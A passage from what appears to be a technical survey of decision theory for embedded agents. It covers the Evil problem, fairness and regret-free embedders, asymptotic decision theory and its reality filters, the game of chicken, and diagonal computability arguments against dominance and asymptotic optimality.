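The agent loses because Omega knows its actual choice. Suppose instead that the agent took the shiny box with probability 0.505 by tossing a coin whose outcome Omega could not foresee, and that Omega could only make an independent draw with the same probability. Each constant strategy would still earn $505, as would any independent mixture of the two, so the agent would tie with both rivals. Independent draws would therefore prevent the agent's loss in the Evil problem, even though they are the reason the smoothed agent does badly in the matching game.

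The original theorem allowed agents to output probabilities, which in effect gives them such a coin. In the comments on the write-up, its author objects that this assumes perfect randomisation. The author prefers to treat randomising as an action that consults a random-number generator in the environment, whose output may be correlated with other things there. The participants in the discussion also come to agree that the Evil problem does not refute the original theorem, because the theorem concerned the limit of the agent's behaviour as the smoothing goes to zero, which Omega may be unable to compute.

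Tossing a coin helps the agent only if Omega needs to know how the coin lands. Suppose there are ten plain boxes, and Omega puts $1,000 in the one the agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The smallest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 is at most 1/10, so the agent averages at most $100 a round. If it chooses each box with equal probability, the money is always in box 1, and a rival that always takes box 1 earns $1,000 every time. Omega needs to know only the agent's probabilities here, and the agent cannot hide those by tossing a coin.

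### Fairness as dependence on the action alone

The original paper on asymptotic decision theory used the same notion of fairness as *Problematic Problems for TDT*, in which a problem is fair if agents that select the same action get the same result. The Evil problem suggests that this notion counts too many problems as fair. Adding the requirement that a problem not single out any theory does not remove the difficulty.

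Suppose Omega tosses a coin before a version of Newcomb's problem. On heads it simulates a follower of causal decision theory, and on tails a follower of timeless decision theory. It puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent takes only that box. Only the simulated follower of timeless decision theory does so, so the closed box is full half the time. A real follower of timeless decision theory also takes only the closed box and averages $500,000, while a real follower of causal decision theory takes both boxes and averages $501,000.

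Omega treats the two theories alike here, but the follower of timeless decision theory still does worse. It can't catch up by taking both boxes, because its simulation would do the same, so the closed box would be empty and everyone would get $1,000. The follower of causal decision theory benefits because the simulated agent takes only the closed box, which a simulation of a causal decision theorist would never do.

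Greene's condition of theory-extensionality doesn't clearly settle such cases. In the Evil problem, a rival's reward depends on which box the rival takes and which box the targeted theory recommends. This rule doesn't refer to the rival's own theory. But when a follower of the targeted theory plays, the same rule does refer to the theory the agent is using. It is hard to say whether that reference is "essential", because the rule is the same for everyone.

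Requiring payoffs to depend only on the agent's action also excludes problems that nobody designed to be unfair. Suppose two programs for the hold-and-grab problem both always hold. If one is a single line of code, the predictor may be certain that it will hold, and it earns 0.9 a round. If the other is so convoluted that the predictor gives only a 70% chance that it will hold, it earns 0.63. A programmer might reasonably want a theory that recommends the simpler program, but the problem is unfair under this definition.

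Continuity extends the same idea to agents that act almost alike. Suppose an embedder gives a payoff of 1 to an agent that goes left with certainty and 0 to any other agent. An agent that goes right with probability 1/t in round t approaches "always left" but gets 0 in every round. It seems unreasonable to blame a learning agent for this, and continuity rules the embedder out. Continuity does not rule out the Evil problem, because with Omega's prediction held fixed, a small change in the probability of taking the shiny box changes the expected payoff only slightly.

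### Regret-free embedders

The 2018 write-up proposes a definition that does exclude the Evil problem. Let am(F) be the argmax agent for embedder F, and let am(H) be the argmax agent for some other embedder H, with the same list of agents and the same logical inductor. F is regret-free if, for every H,

lim inf (Eₜ[Fₜ(am(F))] − Eₜ[Fₜ(am(H))]) ≥ 0  as t → ∞

Both terms are payoffs in F. The second is what the agent would earn in F if it chose its actions as though H were the real problem. In a regret-free embedder, the argmax agent cannot expect to gain in the long run by being wrong about which problem it faces.

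The Evil problem fails this test. Let H give 1 for taking the plain box and 0 for taking the shiny one. The argmax agent for H always takes the plain box, which is worth $505 a round in the Evil problem. The argmax agent for the real embedder expects $5.05 a round. It would be about $500 a round better off if it wrongly believed the embedder was H, because Omega's predictions would no longer track its choices.

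A modified version of the problem passes, in which the embedder also puts the action into Omega's prediction, so Omega punishes whoever is choosing. "Always plain" then earns nothing and "always shiny" earns $10. The argmax agent takes the shiny box and earns $10, and no false belief could earn it more. Agents using any other theory face the same two possibilities. Greene discusses a similar case in which Death predicts which of two cities a person will travel to and waits there, and one city is more pleasant. Nearly everyone dies whatever theory they use, so the better theory is the one that recommends the more pleasant city.

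If Omega predicts whoever is playing, the choice between these embedders affects actual earnings. An agent using the modified embedder always takes the shiny box and earns $10 a round, while one using the original keeps trying to get the $1,000 it could have had and earns about half as much.

The definition has a convenient consequence. For any agent b on the list, let H pay 1 for taking the same action as b and 0 for anything else. The argmax agent for H copies b, so the inequality becomes

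lim inf (Eₜ[Fₜ(am(F))] − Eₜ[Fₜ(b)]) ≥ 0  as t → ∞

This is the expected-payoff criterion. On a regret-free embedder, the argmax agent therefore has no lasting predictable losses to any agent on its list, and if feedback is prompt enough, it also dominates those agents on actual payoffs. But this follows almost directly from the definition, so a theorem restricted to regret-free embedders is nearly circular. The hard part is finding out which embedders are regret-free.

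The definition can also classify a problem as unfair when the fault is the agent's. The matching game would be unfair to the smoothed argmax agent, which earns 1/2 but would earn 1 if it believed that only going left earned anything. The same game is regret-free for the unsmoothed agent.

A related objection in the write-up is that the definition mentions only the argmax agent, so it permits an environment that systematically punishes some other decision theory. For example, Omega could target followers of evidential decision theory, and the problem would count as fair as long as the argmax agent had nothing to regret. A comparison on such problems would favour the argmax agent from the start.

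The author notes that an obvious repair, defining fairness relative to the agent under test, would make perfectly reasonable games count as unfair for simple agents. Suppose an agent goes left if its embedder pays at least 0.5 for left, and otherwise goes right, whatever right pays. In a game that pays 0.6 for left and 1 for right, it goes left. If it had believed that left paid nothing, it would have gone right and earned 0.4 more. The game is therefore not regret-free for this agent, so it would count as unfair even though the agent's own bad decision rule caused the loss.

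*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* instead compares two estimates of an action's worth: the expected payoff when the embedder receives the action directly, and the expected payoff when the embedder receives the agent itself, given that the agent takes that action. The estimates differ in the Evil problem, where inserting "always plain" gives $505 but the argmax agent gets nothing whenever it takes the plain box. The follow-up's theorem requires the two estimates to agree in the true embedder, at least for choices that the agent has a real chance of making. Its author observes that in the known toy games where they disagree, another embedder describes the agent's actual results equally well, and the estimates agree in that embedder. The modified Evil problem, where Omega's prediction follows the action, is one such embedder.

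## Learning which environment one is in: asymptotic decision theory

The argmax agent works only if someone gives it the right embedder. Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) tries to learn from its own payoffs which embedder to use. ADT dates from late 2016, some months after the first version of LIDT.

### The algorithm

In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, ADT has four inputs:

- a finite list of embedders, each a guess about how the environment works
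- a finite list of computable agents to copy
- a sequence of tolerances δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, … that shrinks to zero
- a logical inductor with fast feedback on the agent's real payoffs

Let Uₜ be the agent's actual payoff in round t. Fast feedback means that the theorem prover has output an interval containing Uₜ by round t + 1. The definition uses an interval because the exact payoff may have infinitely many digits, which would make it hard for traders to tell how their bets on it turned out.

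Each round has three steps. ADT first tests every embedder F on the list by inserting itself. It compares what its logical inductor expects ADT to earn in F with what it expects ADT to earn in reality:

gap = |Eₜ[Fₜ(ADTₜ)] − Eₜ[Uₜ]|

The reality filter Rₜ(F) is 1 if this gap is zero, falls linearly to 0 as the gap grows to δₜ, and is 0 for larger gaps. With δₜ = 0.01, a gap of 0.002 gives a filter value of 0.8. The filter changes gradually so that traders, whose orders must vary continuously with prices, can respond to it. ADT can insert itself because a program can contain a quotation of its own source code, and the inductor can price statements about what that code will do.

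Next, ADT works out how much it could earn if F were correct and it acted accordingly. This is the expected payoff in F of the argmax agent for F:

Vₜ(F) = Eₜ[Fₜ(am(F)ₜ)]

We call this the argmax value of F. ADT picks the embedder with the largest product Rₜ(F) × Vₜ(F), then does what that embedder's argmax agent does. The choice is optimistic because, among the embedders that match its results, ADT picks the one in which it could do best.

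Suppose going left yields 0.3 and going right yields 0.6. The list contains the true embedder F and a wrong one, G, in which left yields 0.9 and right yields 0.6. If ADT picks G, it goes left and gets 0.3 instead of the 0.9 that G predicts. After enough such rounds, G fails the filter, and ADT switches to F and goes right.

But G is correct about going right, so while ADT goes right, G matches reality again. Let q be the inductor's probability that ADT will go left this round. The gap for G is then 0.6 × q. If F passes the filter fully, ADT picks G only when Rₜ(G) × 0.9 exceeds 0.6, which requires a gap below δₜ/3 and therefore a q below δₜ/1.8. At δₜ = 0.018, that threshold is 1%. ADT goes right when q is above the threshold and left when it is below, so q stays near the threshold, which shrinks to zero. ADT therefore retests the left option from time to time, although it isn't programmed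 to explore.

The write-up counts ADT's lack of exploration steps as an advantage. LIDT's estimate for an action can stay wrong forever if LIDT never takes the action, as in the manipulated bets of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. But an embedder is a function, so the inductor can learn its payoff for an untried action by calculation. If that payoff is attractive, ADT tries the action and finds out whether the embedder was accurate.

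The true embedder should pass the test. The write-up proves that if the environment really does run F on ADT's action with fresh random bits in each round, the gap for F converges to zero. If the price of the real payoff kept exceeding the price of Fₜ(ADTₜ) by some ε, a trader could sell a small fraction of a share in the real payoff, buy the same fraction of a share in the embedder's payoff, and repeat this until it had traded one whole share of each. The two payoffs differ only by chance, and the differences nearly cancel over many rounds, so the trader's final position would be worth almost nothing and it would keep a profit of about ε.

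### One-boxing without exploration

Agent simulates predictor pays $1,000 for taking both boxes, plus $1,000,000 times the predicted probability p of taking one. LIDT ends up taking both. ADT can find out what a one-boxer earns without exploring. Suppose its list contains an embedder, Responsive, in which the prediction follows the inserted action, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The argmax agent for Responsive always takes one box. If ADT learns to use this embedder, it takes one box too, p approaches 1, and ADT earns nearly $1,000,000 a round.

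This result depends on which other embedders are on the list. Suppose we add a second embedder, Frozen, which changes only the action and keeps the real prediction about ADT. When we insert ADT itself, both embedders give the same expected payoff as reality, so both pass the filter. The argmax value of Responsive is $1,000,000, and that of Frozen is $1,000 + $1,000,000 × p. Frozen therefore has the higher value when p is above 0.999, and ADT takes both boxes; when p is below 0.999, Responsive has the higher value and ADT takes one. If the predictor uses the same prices as ADT, p settles at 0.999. ADT then takes both boxes in one round out of a thousand and averages $999,001, which is $999 less than a constant one-boxer earns.

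Despite that small loss, ADT still earns almost a thousand times as much as LIDT. The write-up gave a 90% probability that the same feature would help in two other problems. One is Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver who is good at reading people finds a traveller stranded in the desert. The driver will give the traveller a lift only if the traveller is going to pay on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but travellers who would refuse never get there. An embedder that puts the inserted action into the driver's prediction gives the payer the better result.

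In XOR Blackmail, a reliable predictor knows whether a homeowner has a termite infestation that will cost $1,000,000. The predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Someone who pays after getting the letter can infer that the house is sound, so the expected payoff conditional on paying looks high. But paying doesn't remove termites. If 1% of houses have them, homeowners who always refuse lose $10,000 on average. Those who always pay lose $10,990, because they also pay $1,000 whenever the house is sound. Comparing the two inserted policies shows that refusing is better.

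ADT doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, because it treats the digit of π as settled. A commenter suggested using a small amount of computation to select which agent to copy, before the digit is known, and then running that agent with much more computation. The commenter found this unsatisfying because there is no natural rule for how small the first amount should be.

### The charge that ADT crashes into itself

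ADT's developers set the theory aside for some time because it appeared to fail in the game of chicken. In this game, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the 2018 write-up's version, a driver who swerves gets 0.8, and a driver who goes straight gets 1 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash.

Demski made this criticism in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, which appeared by the end of 2017. Both drivers are ADT agents, and three embedders seem to describe the game. The embedders differ in how the opponent responds to the agent we insert.

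| Embedder | The opponent | "Always straight" earns | "Always swerve" earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The inserted agent itself | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spoofer | An ADT agent that plays against the inserted agent | 1, because the opponent learns to swerve | 0.8 |
| Delusion | An ADT agent that assumes it faces ADT, whoever it really faces | The probability that the opponent swerves | 0.8 |

If we insert ADT, all three embedders seem to describe the real game of ADT against ADT, so Demski argued that all three would pass the reality filter. ADT then picks the most optimistic one, Spoofer, in which going straight earns the maximum payoff of 1. Each driver acts as though it moves first and the other will adapt, so both go straight and crash.

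Demski considered whether the fault lay in assuming that an agent can get another agent's results by copying its strategy. ADT relies on this assumption to succeed in agent simulates predictor, so any repair would probably also stop it from taking one box there. Demski instead blamed the filter that let Spoofer through, because the argmax agent only uses the embedder it receives. The filter checks that an embedder matches reality when we insert ADT, but Demski thought it should check the policy that ADT will select. This check would reject Spoofer, in which "always straight" earns 1, more than ADT can really get. Demski suspected that such a check might turn ADT into something like LIDT.

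### The rebuttal and the reply

The 2018 write-up argues that ADT can't settle on crashing. If it converged to going straight, it would earn 0 in every late round. In Spoofer, the opponent considers only one embedder, a game against a driver who always goes straight, so it learns to swerve and ADT earns 1. Spoofer fails the filter because this payoff differs from the 0 that ADT actually earns. That leaves Copy and Delusion, where swerving is better against a driver who goes straight, so ADT would swerve, contradicting the assumption. The write-up attributes the original mistake to using the name "ADT" for both an opponent with a single embedder and one with all three.

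This shows that ADT doesn't end up crashing in every round, but not that it settles on swerving. If it did settle on swerving, it would get 0.8 whatever its opponent did, so Spoofer would match reality again, and going straight in Spoofer would still yield 1. Spoofer can therefore return, like the wrong embedder in the left-and-right example, but only at a rate that shrinks with δₜ.

A commenter who had helped to invent ADT at first welcomed the rebuttal, then objected that it had changed the embedder. In the commenter's version of Spoofer, the opponent knows which program it is facing. If we insert ADT's program, the opponent is an ADT agent that knows it faces ADT, as in the real game. The payoffs in the embedder and in reality are provably equal, so the logical inductor gives them the same expectation even if both are 0. Spoofer therefore passes the filter while ADT crashes every time.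 A simple program that always goes straight still earns 1 in this embedder, because the opponent knows it isn't facing ADT and swerves. The commenter attributed the disagreement to the rebuttal's embedding actions instead of agents.

The write-up's author replied that, under the original theorem's continuity condition, an ADT agent that always goes straight can't earn 0 in an embedder where "always straight" earns 1. The commenter agreed that continuity rules out the program-reading Spoofer and concluded that the answer may depend on whether ADT considers discontinuous embedders.

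Both arguments are sound for the embedders they describe. The 2018 definition settles the question for its version of ADT, because its embedders receive only an action and so can't distinguish between programs that take the same action. But an opponent that reads source code might treat those programs differently, and this version of ADT can't represent that.

### Conjecture 1

With Spoofer excluded, the write-up proposes Conjecture 1 to replace the failed dominance theorem. The conjecture is that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, then ADT dominates the argmax agent for F on every embedder F whose reality filter has a lim inf above zero. In other words, ADT would eventually do as well as if someone had given it any one of the embedders that survive the filter.

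A trading argument proves a special case. Let F be the true embedder, and suppose that the argmax value of some other embedder G keeps exceeding that of every other embedder on the list, F included, by at least ε, so that ADT predictably picks G. In each such round, a trader makes four trades:

- It buys the payoff of am(G) in F and sells the payoff of am(G) in G.
- It sells the payoff of ADT in F and buys the payoff of ADT in G.

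Both embedders pass the filter, so the last two prices cancel. Because F is regret-free, the payoff of am(G) in F is priced no higher, in the limit, than the argmax value of F. The trader therefore collects at least ε. ADT picks G and acts exactly as am(G) does, so the four positions cancel and the trader owes nothing. No efficient trader can do this forever against a logical inductor, so G can't stay ranked first.

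The argument fails if several embedders are nearly tied, because the trader can't predict which one ADT will pick. The trader could make its bets conditional on ADT picking G, but then the relevant price is the payoff of am(G) in G given that ADT picks G, which may be lower than the argmax value of G.

Chicken has such a tie. Let the list of embedders contain only Copy and Delusion, and let the agents be "swerve", "straight" and "swerve with probability 0.9", which uses a random-number generator. In Copy, if both drivers swerve with probability s, each expects

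0.8 × s + (1 − s) × s = 1.8s − s²

This reaches its maximum of 0.81 at s = 0.9. In Delusion, swerving yields 0.8 and going straight yields the probability that the real opponent swerves.

ADT can't settle on Copy, because it would then swerve 90% of the time, and going straight in Delusion would yield 0.9. It can't settle on Delusion either. If the opponent swerved more than 80% of the time, ADT would go straight, and if the opponent swerved less often, ADT would swerve. Since the opponent is the same program, the probability of swerving would settle at 0.8, so Delusion would yield 0.8, less than the 0.81 from Copy.

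The result is a mixture. Let c be the probability that ADT picks Copy, and suppose it always goes straight when it picks Delusion. The opponent then swerves with probability 0.9 × c. Going straight in Delusion is worth exactly 0.81 when c = 0.9, so ADT picks Copy in 90% of rounds and Delusion in 10%. Both drivers run the same program and pick the same embedder, so they crash in every Delusion round. ADT averages

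0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.729

Each argmax agent expects 0.81 in its own embedder, which is 0.081 more per round than ADT gets there, so ADT dominates neither. When the write-up appeared in September 2018, its author was only moderately sure that this was the only stable outcome and had not shown that Delusion was regret-free. A month later, the follow-up *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* treated chicken as a counterexample to Conjecture 1.

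ADT fails in the same way, on a smaller scale, in agent simulates predictor with Responsive and Frozen on the list. Here it is easy to check that both embedders are regret-free, since one-boxing always pays the most in Responsive and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every round of Frozen. Yet ADT earns $999 less per round than the argmax agent for Responsive.

### Two stricter filters

Delusion passes the reality filter because it gives the right average payoff for ADT, 0.729. But it gives the wrong payoff for the rounds in which ADT acts on it. Inserting "always straight" into Delusion gives 0.81, but when ADT picks Delusion and goes straight, ADT always crashes and gets 0.

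One remedy, judging each embedder by the payoff ADT expects given that it picks that embedder, brings back LIDT's problem with manipulated bets. The follow-up avoids this by multiplying each conditional error by the probability of its condition. A conditional price can be badly wrong only if its condition is improbable, in which case the product is close to zero.

Let Pₜ(G) be the probability that ADT picks embedder G, and let a vertical bar mean "given that ADT picks". The new reality filter for F requires

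Σ Pₜ(G) × |Eₜ[Fₜ(ADTₜ) | G] − Eₜ[Uₜ | G]| < δₜ

where the sum runs over every embedder G on the list. F must now be right about ADT's payoff after each choice that ADT might plausibly make, and not only on average. Delusion still passes, because with ADT inserted it is exactly the real game.

The other new filter compares causal with evidential reasoning. For each embedder, it starts with the argmax value and subtracts the payoff that ADT itself gets in that embedder when ADT picks it. It multiplies this difference by the probability that ADT picks the embedder, and the embedder passes only if the product is below a shrinking tolerance. For Delusion, the product is 0.1 × (0.81 − 0) = 0.081, so Delusion fails once the tolerance drops below that. For Copy, it is 0.9 × (0.81 − 0.81) = 0. Delusion can still pass when ADT almost never picks it, but the highest probability of being picked at which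 it can pass goes to zero, and ADT's average payoff rises to 0.81.

### The October 2018 theorem

With both filters in place, the follow-up proves a version of Conjecture 1. It needs an embedder F on the list that meets four conditions:

1. The average gap between ADT's expected and actual payoffs goes to zero.
2. The average gap between the expected and actual payoffs in F of the argmax agent for F goes to zero.
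3. F passes the new reality filter, in the sense that its filter value converges to 1.
4. F passes the filter that compares causal with evidential reasoning, in the same sense.

The conclusion is that

lim inf (1/t) × [(U₁ − F₁(am(F)₁)) + … + (Uₜ − Fₜ(am(F)ₜ))] ≥ 0  as t → ∞

so ADT has sublinear regret relative to the argmax agent for F.

The proof first splits ADT's expected payoff by which embedder it picks. For a finite list of embedders, a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues implies that, in the limit, Eₜ[Uₜ] is the sum of Pₜ(G) × Eₜ[Uₜ | G] over all G. Embedders that ADT is very unlikely to pick contribute almost nothing to this sum, so only the others matter.

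A plausible embedder can clearly fail a filter only finitely often while F offers a payoff well above zero. An embedder that fails a filter counts as worth nothing, so ADT will pick F instead, and a trader who bet against the failing embedder would make a sure profit each time. If F offers almost nothing, ADT can't lose much by comparison.

That leaves the rounds in which every plausible embedder passes both filters. For each such G,

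Eₜ[Uₜ | G] ≈ Eₜ[Gₜ(ADTₜ) | G] ≈ Vₜ(G) ≥ Vₜ(F) − a small error

The new reality filter justifies the first step, and the causal-evidential filter justifies the second. The inequality holds because ADT picks the embedder with the highest value. Averaging over the plausible embedders shows that ADT's expected payoff is at least Vₜ(F), apart from an error that goes to zero. Conditions 1 and 2 turn this result about expected payoffs into one about actual payoffs.

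The first two conditions concern learning. Condition 1 is plausible because the inductor receives prompt feedback on ADT's real payoffs, but the author found no proof of it. The difficulty is that a trader that stakes a fraction of its wealth each round must calculate how much it could still lose. This depends on the list of proven statements, which a trader in a logical inductor can't necessarily access. The author suggests giving each trader its own worst-case value as an extra input, which would make condition 1 provable. Condition 2 is a stronger assumption, because feedback on what the argmax agent would have earned may be rare, and the prices could stay wrong over long clusters of rounds.

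The proof uses only part of the new reality filter. A single filter that compares what ADT actually earns when it picks G with the argmax value of G, again weighted by the probability of picking G, would be enough for the proof. This filter is close to the check Demski had asked for, but it would discard useful evidence because it would not test whether G correctly predicts what happens when ADT picks another embedder.

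### A weak benchmark

The original theorem compared the argmax agent with every agent on its list. The October theorem compares ADT only with the argmax agent for the true embedder, and that agent may do badly. A commenter on the follow-up makes this objection and points out that the argmax agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee the agent's exploration, for instance because both use the same logical inductor.

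We can apply the new filters to Responsive and Frozen. When ADT takes one box, it actually earns $1,000,000 × p, while Responsive gives $1,000,000. When ADT takes both, it earns $1,000 + $1,000,000 × p, while Responsive gives $1,000. The new reality filter weights these errors by their probabilities and adds them, which gives $2,000,000 × p × (1 − p). At p = 0.999 the total is $1,998, or about 0.002 after rescaling, so Responsive fails once δₜ falls below that. Frozen has no error in either case and passes both filters.

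ADT therefore switches to Frozen and takes both boxes. As p falls, Responsive's error grows at first, so ADT doesn't switch back until p is close to zero. From then on, the share of rounds in which it takes one box approaches zero, and its earnings approach $1,000 a round, while a rival that always takes one box earns $1,000,000. The theorem still holds, with Frozen as the true embedder, because the argmax agent for Frozen earns no more than ADT does.

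So the repair that stops ADT from crashing in chicken also stops it from taking one box, its best-known success, at least on this list. Without Frozen, ADT would take one box, but only because the list's author had left out an embedder that matches ADT's results exactly.

Another comment under the follow-up generalises this point. An embedder that uses LIDT's conditional expected payoffs always passes both filters. Any other embedder that passes must assign the same payoff as LIDT to the action it recommends. It can differ only by giving some other action a lower payoff, so its argmax value can never be higher than that of the LIDT-like embedder. The commenter knew of no example in which the repaired ADT does better than LIDT. The argument assumes that the list contains the LIDT-like embedder, but an agent meant to learn about an unknown environment could hardly exclude it.

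### Why the list has to be finite

Optimism also prevents ADT from working with an infinite list of embedders. The write-up illustrates this with a button. In embedder n, the first n presses give an electric shock and every later press gives a reward of 1, so in embedder 0 every press gives the reward. In the true embedder, which is also on the list, every press gives a shock.

After n shocks, the agent has refuted embedders 0 to n − 1, but in embedder n the next press earns 1. The agent presses again, gets another shock and moves on to embedder n + 1. If a shock earns 0 and leaving the button alone earns 0.5, the agent loses half a point every round, forever. With a finite list, it would eventually run out of embedders that make the button attractive.

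A commenter suggested penalising more complex embedders, as algorithms for choosing among infinitely many options do with more complex options. If we subtracted n/100 from the value of embedder n, for example, the agent would stop pressing after about 50 shocks. But if the button started giving rewards after 80 shocks, the agent would never find out.

The follow-up considers a finite list that grows over time. The aim would be to prove that, for every sufficiently well-behaved computable environment, some agent with a slowly growing list eventually learns to act on the true embedder. The follow-up describes four obstacles.

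As the list of embedders grows, so does the number of shares, and we can no longer prove that ADT's expected payoff splits by embedder, because the theorem behind the split covers only combinations of a bounded number of shares. Betting against a bad embedder also becomes less profitable. With n embedders, a plausible one may have a probability of only about 1/n, so the trader's profit from each mistake shrinks as n grows. If the profits from infinitely many mistakes add up to a finite amount, the trader doesn't exploit the market, and the mistakes can continue. The author thinks it may be possible to get around this by showing that the total probability of all failing embedders goes to zero.

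Each embedder may also be wrong by up to the tolerance δₜ, so the errors of n embedders can add up to as much as nδₜ. If the list gains one embedder per round, δₜ must shrink faster than 1/t. But if it shrinks too fast, the true embedder fails the filter as well.

The author considers getting the true embedder through the filter the largest obstacle, and it arises even with a finite list. The true embedder's gap goes to zero, but the filter compares it with a tolerance, δₜ, that also goes to zero. The true embedder passes fully in the limit only if its gap shrinks faster than δₜ. No proof gives a rate for the gap, and the author allows that it may shrink more slowly than any computable rate. Condition 3 of the theorem assumes that the true embedder gets through. Keeping δₜ fixed would let it through, but would also allow a permanent loss. With ten embedders and both tolerances fixed at 0.001,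 the error terms in the proof could add up to about 0.02 a round.

Even with a growing list, ADT would still optimise each round's action separately and so couldn't plan a sequence of moves.

Later research on these questions took other approaches instead of extending the October theorem to a growing list. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning for cases where we can't assume the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) developed a different standard for agents that can't carry out every relevant computation.

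## Computability: which agents can meet the criterion

ADT's guarantees cover only the embedders on a finite list. A short proof shows that no computable agent can dominate every computable rival on every computable embedder.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, and a program computes pₜ, the probability that the agent goes left in round t. We build an environment that runs this program, then gives a reward of 1 for the action the agent is less likely to take and 0 for the other. If both are equally likely, it rewards left. The agent takes the rewarded action with a probability equal to the smaller of pₜ and 1 − pₜ, so its expected reward is at most 1/2 per round.

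A rival that runs the same program and always takes the less likely action earns 1 in every round, so its average lead is at least 1/2 and the agent does not dominate it. The environment and the rival are both computable because the agent is. With k actions instead of two, the least likely action has probability at most 1/k, so the agent's expected reward is at most 1/k per round.

Some programs produce pₜ only as a sequence of ever closer approximations, and no general method can determine from these whether pₜ is exactly 1/2. The environment can instead compute pₜ to within 0.01 and reward the action that looks less likely. The true probability of that action is at most 0.51, and a rival that repeats the calculation still earns 1.

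Lattimore and Hutter give a version of this argument for agents that don't randomise. Their environment gives a reward of 1 for any action the agent does not take, so the agent receives nothing while the best policy receives 1. They note that this leaves open whether an agent with access to random numbers could meet the criterion. Rewarding the less likely action instead extends the argument to every agent whose action probabilities a program can compute.

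The argument doesn't contradict the guarantee that exponential weights keeps external regret low against a finite list of programs, because the agent can't act if the diagonal rival is on the list. The agent first needs to know what the rival will do, and the rival has to run the agent to choose its own action, so neither program ever finishes. This problem doesn't arise if the list contains only "always left" and "always right". Those two together earn exactly 1 per round, and exponential weights earns nearly as much as the better one.

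The argmax agent also has a diagonal environment, because a logical inductor's prices on each day are computable and so the agent is too. It also fails the expected-payoff criterion in that environment. The rival's payoff of 1 follows from how the programs work, so the agent's own logical inductor assigns the rival an expected payoff that approaches 1, but assigns the agent no more than about 1/2.

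### Agents that no environment can run

The diagonal environment has to compute the agent's probabilities before it can give a reward. If the agent's action is limit-computable but not computable, no program can do this in every round. Take an agent that goes left in round t if the tth program in a list of all programs halts, and right otherwise. If a program predicted this agent correctly in all but finitely many rounds, we could correct the remaining predictions and solve the halting problem. So any computable environment designed to reward the opposite action makes infinitely many mistakes.

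The environment can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. For all this argument shows, it might be right in 99% of rounds, leaving the agent with an average of 0.01 a round. An uncomputable agent therefore escapes this proof of failure but can still do badly. To do well, it has to use its extra power to find out which actions earn more reward. For example, an agent could have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly tells it whether any given program halts. It could use the oracle to check whether a given environment program will finish for each action, then run the program and take the better action. Programs with a halting oracle compute exactly the limit-computable functions, so this agent is limit-computable.

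The original version of ADT relied on a similar gap. Its dominance theorem avoids the Evil problem because Omega may not be able to compute the limit of the agent's action as a tolerance ε goes to zero. In the comments on the 2018 write-up, one of the theory's inventors added that the limit blocks the problem even for agents that can't randomise.

The inventor also saw that, by the same reasoning, if no environment can contain the agent, then a game of chicken between two ADT agents is not well defined either. To state the game, we have to give both drivers the same fixed ε and build that value into the embedders. But once ε is fixed, a program can compute the agent's behaviour, and Omega can use that program too. The limit therefore protects the agent from Omega only by excluding games against a copy of itself, which is a serious drawback for a theory of agents that live inside their environments.

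The protection also fails if environments can be limit-computable. For a given round, suppose a program produces a sequence of estimates that converge to the agent's probability of going left. The environment starts by marking left as the rewarded action. Whenever the latest estimate gives the marked action a probability above 0.6, the environment marks the other action instead. Once all further estimates lie within 0.05 of the limit, the mark can switch at most once more, because the newly marked action's estimated probability starts below 0.4 and can't rise above 0.5. The final mark is therefore limit-computable, and the agent takes the marked action with a probability of at most 0.6. A limit-computable rival that uses the same procedure to find the marked action, and takes it, earns 1.

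The diagonal argument also applies at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies uncomputable problems. Each level consists of what a program could compute with a halting oracle for the level below. An agent can be too hard to compute for any environment below its own level to use the argument against it, but some environment at its own level always can.

### Asymptotic optimality

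Since a limit-computable agent can escape the diagonal argument for computable environments, the next step is to ask what it can achieve there. Most of the known results use Lattimore and Hutter's two standards, which allow an agent's past actions to affect later payoffs. Let rₖ be the payoff in round k and γₖ the weight the agent gives it. The value of a policy at round t is the expectation of

(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

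Dividing by the remaining weights keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every date. The agent's shortfall is the value of the best policy for the true environment, starting from the agent's own history, minus the value of the agent's policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this shortfall to go to zero in every environment of a class, while weak asymptotic optimality requires only that its running average go to zero.

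Dominance over a rival class is a weaker demand in one respect, because the agent only has to match the stated rivals, not the best possible policy. But a rival's payoffs count from round one, whereas the best policy in Lattimore and Hutter's definitions starts from the agent's situation at round t. If the agent has ruined its prospects by then, the benchmark is lower too. External regret has the same weakness.

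Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments uses two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing long runs of down, since each run would bring its value well below 1/2. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by 1% a round and, after some round T, never plays down 29 times in a row. The second environment is identical, except that after round T the 29th consecutive down, and every down from then on, gives a reward of 1. An agent that starts playing down then and continues gets 0 for 28 rounds and 1 in every later round, for a value of 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75. The first agent never plays down long enough to tell the two environments apart, so its value stays at 0.5 or less.

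The weak standard lets an agent keep exploring, as long as it does so less and less often. With the same 1% discount, an agent that explores for 29 rounds starting at each power of two spends at most 580 of its first million rounds exploring. For geometric discounting, where the weight falls by a fixed percentage each round, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The agent is uncomputable, as the diagonal argument shows it must be.

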